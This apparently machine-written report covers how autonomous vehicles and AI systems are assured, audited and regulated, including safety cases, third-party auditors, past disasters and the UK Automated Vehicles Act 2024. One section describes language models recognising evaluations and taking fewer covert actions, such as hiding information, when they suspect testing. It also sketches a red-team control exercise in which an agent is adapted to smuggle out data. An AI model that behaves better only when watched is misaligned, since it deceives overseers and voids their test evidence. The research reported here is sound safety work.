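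The company's first safety report, in October, would be much stronger evidence. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written news brief, reports that the fleet drove 4.99 million kilometres without an injury, and that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have about one chance in 8,000 of such a record. This estimate holds only if Tesla counted its own crashes and the human ones in the same way. In December Tesla announced ten million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included supervised driving.

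A crash count means little without the number of miles driven. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the first two months of Tesla's car without a steering wheel. Eight crashes could be a terrible record or a good one, depending on how far the cars drove. Comparing raw totals between companies would also be unfair, since Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla in October, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

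American regulators could fix much of this. Companies must report crashes, and face investigation if they leave some out, but IIHS points out that they do not have to report miles driven. Its researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage. They also had to go through 736 crash reports to decide which crashes a human driver would have reported to the police, and kept 22%. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh et al., 2026), which presents these results, calls that method unsustainable as fleets grow. An overseer in a city considering a new robotaxi service therefore often has to decide without a crash rate, the number that would help most.

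### Needing to trust the AI less

If nobody can show that a neural network is safe enough, engineers can design the system to depend on it less. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the AI with guards, simpler components that check its behaviour while it runs and override it when a check fails. Engineers can build guards from ordinary software and assure them by the usual methods.

The port's navigation unit is a guard that cuts the power if the vehicle leaves its lanes, so the director can be confident in that boundary even if she has no confidence in the AI.

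Preventing collisions with people is harder, because the guard must also detect them, and good perception usually needs machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difficulty with the Tempe crash. Uber's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as something else, and kept switching until it settled on a bicycle 1.2 seconds before the car hit her. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same perception output would have had the same problem.

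A cruder guard that brakes for anything solid, without identifying it, would be easier to assure. But it would also brake for cardboard boxes, and a port that loses an hour a day to these stops may switch it off. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a solution from nuclear power stations, where the ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system steps in when conditions drift towards a limit, and a simple, highly assured system shuts the plant down if both fail. The second system only has to make shutdowns rare enough for people to tolerate, so nobody has to prove that it is reliable. At the port, a second AI with its own sensors could slow the vehicle early, and the crude guard would brake only when both AIs had missed something.

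Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply two systems' failure rates, because some situations are hard for every system and no feasible amount of testing can show that two systems fail independently. If each system misses one person in 10,000, multiplying gives one in 100 million for the pair, which is far better than the port needs. But polished steel would probably have fooled both of the port's AIs, and the crude brake too if it used a laser.

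The port can also make the job easier. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the operating domain into small parts and choosing a suitable guard for each. A pressure mat would suit the crossings, while a longer-range radar would be more useful on the straight lanes by the quay. They also recommend changing the plan where doing so removes the need for sophisticated perception, such as by putting a driverless shuttle on its own track. At the port, a footbridge over lane six would reduce the risk to people taking the short cut to the canteen more than a better neural network would.

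### Models that may recognise the test

It is harder to argue that the most capable AI models are safe, because they have no clearly defined operating domain. The same model can draft letters for one customer and run a company's servers for another. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a safety case for such a system has to consider every job that people might give it. Guarding these models is also difficult, because judging whether a paragraph is harmful usually requires another AI.

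Safety cases for advanced AI models are still at an early stage. "Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, and, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The first is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working once a model becomes capable enough. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to explain why a model's risks are acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold.

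Unlike the port's vehicles, a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, which is a problem for any argument that it is trustworthy. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had sold diesel cars with software that similarly detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to do this in training without anyone intending it.

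In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. An experiment that year by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research suggests that recognising a test changes how models behave. The more aware models were of being evaluated, the fewer covert actions they took, such as hiding information from their users. The problem has grown since then. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model in November 2026, reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated.

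A model that can recognise tests undermines the statistics of testing, because Kalra and Paddock's formula works only if the test miles resemble the miles to come. Suppose a developer runs a model through 10,000 tests and it never misbehaves. By this formula, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in at most 0.03% of similar tasks. If the model recognised 6,000 of the runs as tests, at most 4,000 count and the limit rises to at least 0.075%. If it recognised them all, the tests provide no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. Developers can usually count only the runs in which a model mentions its suspicion, so they do not know how many it recognised.

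More realistic tests help, and so does checking the model's internal workings as well as its output for signs that it recognises a test. Another approach is to stop relying on good behaviour, as Bloomfield and Rushby do with cars. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI agent working inside the company that built it. A red team, which plays the attacker, adapts the agent to smuggle out secret data by any means it can, while another team tries to stop it. If the safeguards hold against that agent, they should hold against the ordinary one, whatever it intends. The argument still requires that the red team got the most out of the model, that the safeguards work as well in daily use as in the exercise, and that the developer extrapolates cautiously. A model that recognised the exercise and held back would undermine the first condition, but the developer can at least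 see how hard the red team's version tried.

### What to watch after approval

The port's safety case is a set of predictions, and the director can start checking them on the first day. For every hard stop, the port should keep the sensor recordings, the speed, the weather and the software version. It should also record each time a controller stepped in, each camera wash and each change to the yard. Bloomfield and Rushby count logging among the functions that may need the highest assurance, because investigators depend on it. They give the example of the British Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, which people struggled for years to prove had failed while the Post Office prosecuted its branch managers over money they had not stolen.

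A vehicle cannot log a person it failed to detect, so nobody can test the most important claim in the safety case, that the vehicles miss one person in a million encounters, from the vehicles' own logs. Staff have to compare the logs with film from fixed yard cameras. If they check 10,000 encounters a year and the claim is right, they should find a miss about once a century. Finding one in the first year would be strong evidence against the claim, even if nobody was hurt.

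Near misses give a faster signal than injuries because they happen more often. Suppose the fleet normally makes 50 emergency stops a month. By chance alone, the number would reach 75 in fewer than one month in a thousand, so a month with 75 deserves an investigation. The vehicles may not have become more dangerous, since the port may have hired more fitters or an update may have made the vehicles stop more readily. UL 4600 asks developers to tie each such measure to a claim in the safety case and to set a threshold in advance, so that nobody has to decide under pressure whether 75 is a lot.

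Most of this should not reach the director. If she receives every hard stop, she will soon treat them the way the controllers treat alarms that are nearly always false. An engineer can review the stops each week. The director needs to hear immediately about a missed person, a failed guard or a broken condition, such as three days without cleaning. She also needs a monthly page comparing the measures with their thresholds, from someone whose bonus does not depend on how many containers the fleet moves.

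If a guard fails, the vehicle should stop by itself and stay stopped until an engineer has repaired it. If visibility drops below 50 metres, the fleet leaves its operating domain and has to halt or slow down, but the approval stands. A software update suspends the approval for that version until the developer has shown which claims the update affects and repeated the tests that support them. The limit on missed people also follows from the estimate of one every five years. At that rate, the chance of two or more within twelve months is under 2%, so after a second miss in that period the director should assume that the estimate is wrong and withdraw the approval until somebody has explained both misses.

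The approval should also expire after a year even if nothing has gone wrong, so that the system keeps running on its own only if someone decides to renew it. Outside bodies can end an approval sooner. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. California suspended the company's permits that month. Bloomfield and Rushby think Cruise's poor initial response probably made the decision more severe.

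The director will find it harder to be as firm with her own fleet. If stopping it would close the quay, she will be tempted to call the second missed person a one-off and raise the threshold to three. She can guard against this by keeping a few of the old tractors in working order, with enough drivers to run them, and by including their cost in the fleet's price when she approves it.

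## Who answers when the assurance was wrong?

Spare tractors help the port director only if she finds out that the evidence has failed. Until then she relies on the inspection firm's letter, which may be wrong. If it is wrong and someone gets hurt as a result, she can blame the firm, the firm can blame the developer's test data, and the developer can answer that it met the standard. People gave similar answers after three real disasters, two of which were still in court in 2026.

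### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, fuel had touched something hot and ignited in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection.

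Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* sets out who produced the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, found that BAE handed over its work without making clear to the ministry that it had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's team then rated the risk of fire from a hot-air duct, the likely source of ignition, as tolerable.

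Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave blaming a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but part of that record predated the cooling system fed by hot air that engineers added in about 1979 and the permanent refuelling equipment they added in about 1989. There had also been a warning in November 2004, when a duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

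Haddon-Cave named and criticised ten people at the three organisations. He assigned BAE "substantial responsibility" for the safety case and QinetiQ a share (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review*). No court convicted any of the ten. In his December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. These included an independent airworthiness authority and a new structure of duty holders, who are named officers who answer for the risk to life.

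### An airliner that its maker helped to certify

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing employees did much of the checking, because US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer still pays them. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

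In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and many FAA specialists did not know.

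The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes these failures. Democratic staff wrote it, but they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. They found that the project's chief engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing", a phrase quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, but the staff concluded that if two aircraft of a compliant design could crash within five months, the regulations were at fault too.

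In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, so that prosecutors would defer a charge of conspiring to deceive the regulator. According to ch-aviation, the Justice Department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken that agreement, but then negotiated another one. In November 2025 a federal judge let the department drop the charge. Boeing promised a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and Fortune (2025) reports that it may choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor. Boeing will pay the consultant, as it paid checkers involved in the disaster.

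Judge Reed O'Connor said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it. An appeals court upheld his ruling on 31 March 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026) and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors charged only one person over the certification, a Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Claims for damages continue, and Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes a bereaved family preparing to take its claim to a jury.

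### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho. The victims' families count 272 dead. The mining company Vale owned the dam, and The Brazilian Report notes that the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had certified it as stable four months earlier.

TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows. This meant the dam was only 9% stronger than the load on it, while experts Vale had consulted recommended a factor of at least 1.3. In an email obtained by Brazilian investigators, one engineer predicted that Vale would put them up against a wall and ask whether they would sign if the dam did not pass. Prosecutors allege that Vale had already replaced another firm that was unwilling to certify the dam.

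Vale agreed in 2021 to pay about $7 billion in reparations to the state of Minas Gerais. The American markets regulator, the SEC (2022), accused the company of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates since 2016. Vale settled for $56 million without admitting or denying the accusations, according to Claims Journal's *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million* (2023).

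Establishing whether any individual committed a crime has taken much longer. The Brazilian trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD staff began only in February 2026. In early June, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice reopened the cases against Fábio Schvartsman, Vale's chief executive at the time of the collapse. Costa (2026), in *Brumadinho*, describes two further appeals, in which a Vale engineer and three TÜV SÜD engineers asked the court to end the prosecution. The judges unanimously refused on 16 June, as Carneiro reports in *Tragédia de Brumadinho* (2026). Schvartsman, who now runs the steelmaker CSN, faces charges of aggravated homicide and environmental crimes. On 2 December he asked the Supreme Court to end his cases, according to Pedroso de Campos (2026), in *Ex-Vale aciona STF para trancar ações por Brumadinho*.

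About 1,500 people are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for roughly €600 million over the Brumadinho dam collapse in Brazil, and the court has begun hearing engineers as witnesses. The claimants argue that if the company had refused to certify the dam, the authorities would have evacuated people and miners would have stayed away. Their lawyer told the press that Brazilian staff had doubts and gave a German engineer a presentation, and that the decision to certify followed immediately. *Unfall* (Knauth, 2026) reports that TÜV SÜD has always denied liability and maintains that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German manager since 2019 without bringing charges. *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a press release from ECCHR, a human rights group that supported the criminal complaint, warns that the prosecutors' time to bring charges runs out in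 January 2029.

### Why several checks failed together

Each of these systems had more than one check, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case set out to document a conclusion they already believed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this, because people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to try to show that it is unsafe. The port could follow her advice by paying a second reviewer to write the strongest possible case that the fleet is unsafe.

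The conflict of interest at Brumadinho was mainly financial, because Vale chose the inspector, paid it and could replace it. At Boeing it was more personal, since an engineer who delayed the aircraft on the FAA's behalf was delaying her own employer. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this conflict among the House report's five main factors, along with pressure to compete with Airbus. But QinetiQ worked for the Ministry of Defence, not for BAE, and still approved work it had not read. The ministry wanted the safety case finished, so an adviser keen to please it had little reason to cause delay. Having someone other than the developer pay the assurer is therefore not enough if that payer also wants the system approved.

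A certificate can be accurate but useless if its scope is too narrow. TÜV SÜD's defence is that it certified what Brazilian law required, and the FAA's is that the aircraft complied. Similarly, the port's inspection firm could vouch only for braking tests on dry concrete, and its letter would still be accurate after a vehicle failed to stop on a wet night.

Having several people approve a system also gives less protection than it seems to if they rely on each other's judgment. Suppose three reviewers would each catch 80% of serious faults by themselves. If they work independently, all three miss a given fault 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If the second and third sign because they trust the first, all three miss it 20% of the time, which is 25 times as often. On the Nimrod, QinetiQ relied on BAE, and the ministry relied on both.

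### Rituals and sinks

Michael Power, an accounting professor in London, argued in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that auditors can't inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its internal controls. The organisation responds by producing the records that auditors look for. These records reassure people whether or not the work has improved. When an audit fails, people blame that auditor and ask for more auditing.

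Power's account fits the Nimrod case almost exactly. Haddon-Cave complained of safety cases too long for anyone to use and of audits that checked only whether people had followed the process. The account fits the dam badly, because the engineers there did the calculation that mattered and got an alarming answer. Their check became a ritual only when someone had to sign. The 737 MAX falls between the two, since FAA specialists raised real technical objections and managers overruled them. An organisation that thinks ritual is the only problem with its audits may cut the paperwork and leave the inspector just as dependent on the client.

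In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the former bank analyst Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", arrangements that hand a decision to a rule or process so that nobody the victim can reach has the power to change it. An airline passenger who loses a seat can complain to the gate staff, but they only apply a policy, and the people who wrote it never hear the complaint. Davies considers this loss of information as serious as the loss of accountability, because an organisation that hears no complaints cannot correct itself.

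A certificate can act as an accountability sink. Vale could tell the mine's workers that an outside company had found the dam stable, and the outside company could tell them that it had followed the law. Boeing and the FAA could both point to the 737 MAX regulations in a similar way. But an accountability sink need not be permanent, since Haddon-Cave traced the Nimrod's safety case to ten named people within about two years. He had access to the documents, a government that wanted an answer and no need to prove a crime. Prosecutors in Brazil and Munich have to prove one, which partly explains why they have taken much longer. This difference is a reason to prefer inquiries that can find out who decided what without first deciding whom to punish.

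### What changed when auditors stopped working for the polluter

Few people have tested whether a different arrangement makes assurers more honest. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the regulator, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

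Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit, from a central pool. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors whose readings were accurate earned more.

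In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to wrongly report a plant as compliant. Their plants also cut pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants typically differ), and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more honestly under the new rules, which suggests that the old arrangement had corrupted them.

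The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. QinetiQ's example suggests that central payment might have done little without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, since a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later. The port's regulator could use the same approach for the brakes and the camera cleaning by choosing the inspection firm, paying it from a levy on ports and sending someone else to repeat a fifth of the tests. But a second engineer could not spend an afternoon testing a claim that the system misses one person in a million encounters. The engineer would have to check the reasoning behind the claim, and two honest reviewers may disagree about it.

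### Can an injured stranger sue the assurer?

Fear of a lawsuit might also keep an assurer honest. The port can sue its inspection firm for breach of contract. The mechanic has no contract with the firm, so she has to show that it owed her a duty.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, tried to show this after receiving breast implants in 2008. The French manufacturer, PIP, had filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a separate company from TÜV SÜD, had assessed PIP's quality system as European law required. It visited by appointment and never tested the implants. Schmitt had hers removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000.

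The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a body certifying medical devices has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations once there is evidence that a product may not comply. The court accepted that the certification system exists to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide whether a patient could claim damages from the body. Schmitt, the patient in the case, lost in Germany because the courts there found no warning that the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, should have acted on. In a case brought by other patients in France, a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021.

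The judgment gives assurers an awkward incentive to look at very little, since they will then find few warnings. By the court's standard, TÜV SÜD would be in a worse position than TÜV Rheinland was, because TÜV SÜD's own engineers produced the 1.09 figure. This is only a comparison, since the Munich judges have to apply different law to a dam.

A cargo owner fared worse under English law in *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995). The *Nicholas H* developed a crack in its hull, and a surveyor from a classification society, a body that inspects ships and certifies them as fit to sail, called for permanent repairs. When the shipowner objected, the surveyor accepted temporary ones, and the ship sank within days with cargo worth about $6 million. The shipowner, whose liability was limited by law, settled for $500,000, so the cargo's owners sued the society for the rest. The House of Lords held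 by four to one that the society owed them no duty, even if its surveyor had been careless.

That case concerned lost property. Three years later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a home-built aircraft as fit to fly did owe a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. The port's mechanic was also injured, with a broken leg, so in England she would rely on *Perrett*.

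### Would liability drive assurers out?

The judges in the *Nicholas H* case worried that classification societies facing such claims might refuse to survey the ships that most needed it. Suppose the port's inspection firm charges €20,000 for its letter. If one letter in 200 is careless and leads to a claim for €2 million, liability adds an average of €10,000 to the cost of each letter, which the firm could cover by raising its price by half. If the claim were for €600 million, as in Munich, the same odds would add €3 million per letter, and the firm would close or find other work. The port would then have to run its fleet without an outside check or stop running it.

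Some evidence suggests that the supply of assurers is fragile. After the PIP scandal, the EU tightened its requirements for bodies that certify medical devices, and their number fell from roughly 80 in 2012 to about 50 in 2024. Manufacturers complained of long delays. Stricter entry rules, rather than lawsuits, caused much of that fall, and patients may have been better off without some of the bodies that left.

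The arithmetic is a good reason to limit liability but a weak reason to eliminate it. Lawmakers can confine claims to carelessness and bodily injury, require insurance and cap the total, much as German law caps what auditors of company accounts owe for ordinary negligence. An insurer that has to pay for bad letters will also want to check how the firm writes them, so the mechanic has someone with money at stake reviewing the firm's work. A cap set too low would undo this, because the firm could treat an occasional payout as a business expense. If the law gives the mechanic no claim against an assurer, she bears part of the cost of its mistakes while the port and the firm share the savings.

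### Who audits the developers of advanced AI?

AI developers already let outsiders examine their models, though much of this is testing rather than auditing. The UK AI Security Institute, a taxpayer-funded government body, tests models before release by agreement with the companies. So do two specialist testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no fee from companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing.

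METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 was based on good access that came with conditions. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about the model's training. METR could not verify all of the answers and stated that its conclusions depended on them. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed the approval requirement, to its credit, but readers could not know what the report would have contained without it.

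Later that year METR reviewed a document closer to a safety case, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to sabotage the company's work. METR read a version without the redactions in the public one. It agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning.

Companies also buy conventional certificates. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that Schellman, a commercial auditing firm, had certified it under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for assessing risk. Certification does not establish whether a particular model is dangerous, so Power's criticism applies to anyone who reads the certificate as though it did. The client normally pays for certification, as Vale did.

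*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed a more demanding approach with four levels of assurance. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, had just founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a donor-funded group that promotes auditing but doesn't sell audits. The lowest level resembles the best existing practice, with a few weeks of testing and limited access to private information. The highest is meant to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. The paper recommended the first level as a starting point for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

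Legislators have moved more slowly. California's legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits before it passed its law on advanced AI in September 2025. The EU's code of practice asks developers who sign it to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, but excuses them if they search for a qualified one and find none. If few organisations can do the work, that exception could matter a good deal. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would also then mean choosing from a very short list.

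Changing who pays the auditor would also achieve less for AI than it did in Gujarat, where auditors had depended on factories for money. METR depends on developers for access to their models, and a developer that disliked a report could give METR less time with the next model, or none. To give AI auditors the independence that the Gujarat auditors gained, a regulator would have to guarantee their access and their right to publish as well as their fee.

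## How does the law make named people answer for a system that nobody drives?

A developer that gives auditors full access can still mislead them by leaving out its worst test results. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it a crime to mislead the government in this way about self-driving vehicles, with a sentence of up to 14 years in prison if somebody dies. Traffic law had always relied on having a driver to prosecute, so Parliament had to decide who would take the driver's place.

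The Act regulates vehicles on roads and in other public places, so it does not cover the port's fleet while it works behind a fence. Suppose the port is in England and wants to send its vehicles along two kilometres of public road to a rail depot. The director can no longer approve this alone. The Secretary of State for Transport must authorise the vehicles, the developer must answer for how they drive, and the port must hold a licence to run them.

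### Travel that nobody watches

Under section 1, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". To pass the Act's self-driving test, it must be able to travel this way safely and legally. The developer therefore has to show that the vehicles would be safe with the port's control room empty, and cannot count on the controllers' stop buttons to make up for weak brakes. Controllers may still help a vehicle that gets stuck.

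This definition would not have helped the safety driver in Tempe. She was there to monitor the car, so it was not travelling autonomously in the Act's sense, and in Britain she would probably have counted as an ordinary driver.

"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which the Secretary of State must explain in a statement of safety principles. Section 2 requires principles designed to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or reading their phones. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. Each vehicle is assessed for particular places and circumstances, so the port's vehicles could pass for the depot road on a clear day and fail for the same road in fog. The authorisation must state these limits, which gives the operating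 domain legal force.

### Who takes the driver's place?

Section 6 requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. This will typically be the manufacturer or the software developer, according to *Liability to Licensing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test, and it must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. Its name goes on a public register, so a cyclist knocked down on the depot road could look up who answers for the driving.

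If nobody in the vehicle can take over, section 12 also provides for a licensed operator, with general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. On the depot road, the operator would be the port company. Both companies would have duties over dirty cameras. The port company would have to keep the lenses clean, and the developer would have to make sure that a vehicle stopped if it had salt on its lenses. The government could pursue either company or both.

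The Act also defines bad driving for vehicles without a driver. Under section 44, a vehicle commits a traffic infraction if it does anything that would be an offence if a person were in control. The test assumes that nothing can be proved about that hypothetical person's state of mind, so investigators don't have to decide whether software can be careless. The Secretary of State can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single infraction, and can suspend it during an inquiry on suspicion alone.

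Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey, and the Act calls the person in the driving seat the user-in-charge. Under section 47, she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. If the car jumps a red light by itself, the police cannot prosecute her for it. She must still be sober and hold a licence, because the immunity does not cover her own condition or qualifications.

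Under section 48, the user-in-charge loses the immunity if the car has told her to take over and the time allowed has run out. The government's rules must aim to make that warning noticeable and to give her long enough to prepare. The car must drive safely in the meantime and cope safely if she does nothing. If it does not cope safely and an offence results, she can still claim immunity. This comes close to Flemisch and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. Other exceptions to the immunity cover unpaid tolls, bad parking if she walks away from the car, and deliberate tampering that makes it drive itself outside its approved limits. In court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that her time had not run out. She may need the car's records to do that, and the developer may hold them.

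### The longest sentences are for bad evidence

Suppose the developer leaves its dozen failed wet-weather braking tests out of both its report to the director and its application to the Secretary of State. Under section 24, a company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information that the rules or a formal notice require. The offence covers information that would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel, as twelve failed braking tests surely would. The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead, but the company has a defence if it can prove due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine or both.

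Anyone who destroys or alters such information to keep it from the government faces the same maximum. The due diligence defence does not apply to them, because the prosecution must prove that they did it on purpose.

If one of the vehicles fails to stop on the wet depot road and crushes a cyclist's pelvis, section 25 could raise the maximum sentence to 14 years. It applies if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone while the vehicle is driving itself. The prosecution does not have to show that the Secretary of State would have refused the authorisation. The accused has a defence to this more serious charge if they prove that the false information no longer had a significant effect on the risk, perhaps because the developer had since fitted better brakes.

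If the cyclist had been hurt because of a reflection that nobody had thought of, as the fitter was, there would be no offence under either section, however bad the injury, because the developer would have told the government everything it knew. A traffic infraction by itself exposes the company to fines, compliance notices and the loss of its authorisation, but not to prison. The heaviest penalties that companies inside the scheme face under the Act are therefore for what they tell the government, not for how their vehicles drive. People outside the scheme can face heavier penalties, since section 53 allows life imprisonment for anyone who kills a person by using a vehicle with neither a driver nor the required authorisation and licensed operator.

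A company cannot go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. The government may require each company to nominate someone who consents to be responsible for the information it provides. Under section 26, if the company commits an offence by giving false information or withholding information, the nominated person also commits it unless she proves her own due diligence. When deciding whether she is guilty, the court must ignore any due diligence by the company. She could therefore be convicted because she cannot prove that she used the company's systems properly, even if the company is acquitted because those systems were good. The wording of section 25 suggests that she could also face the 14-year maximum, since it applies to anyone who has committed the basic offence.

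Senior managers are harder to convict. Section 27 applies to people with a significant role in running the company or the relevant part of it, but only if they consented to the offence or connived in it. A chief executive who never asked about the braking tests has done neither. Britain's main workplace safety law, passed in 1974, makes managers liable for neglect as well, and under the Rome Statute military commanders can be liable for crimes they should have known about. Because the Act leaves out neglect, senior managers have some reason not to ask about safety tests.

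### What applies in late 2026

The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, up to date to 12 June 2026, lists all of Part 1 as not yet in force, including the self-driving test, the authorised entity, the operator's licence and the offences in sections 24 to 27. Simmons & Simmons expected most of the Act's working provisions to start in the second half of 2027. Under section 2, the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the safety principles, which were still a draft when ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) appeared in September. Nobody can claim the user's immunity until there are authorised vehicles.

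Other provisions have started. Since January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software (Digital Policy Alert, *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*). From January 2027, companies may not advertise a car to British buyers as "driverless" or "self-driving" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that permits for driverless passenger services became available in May 2026, but the section on civil penalties for breaking the permit rules did not start at the same time.

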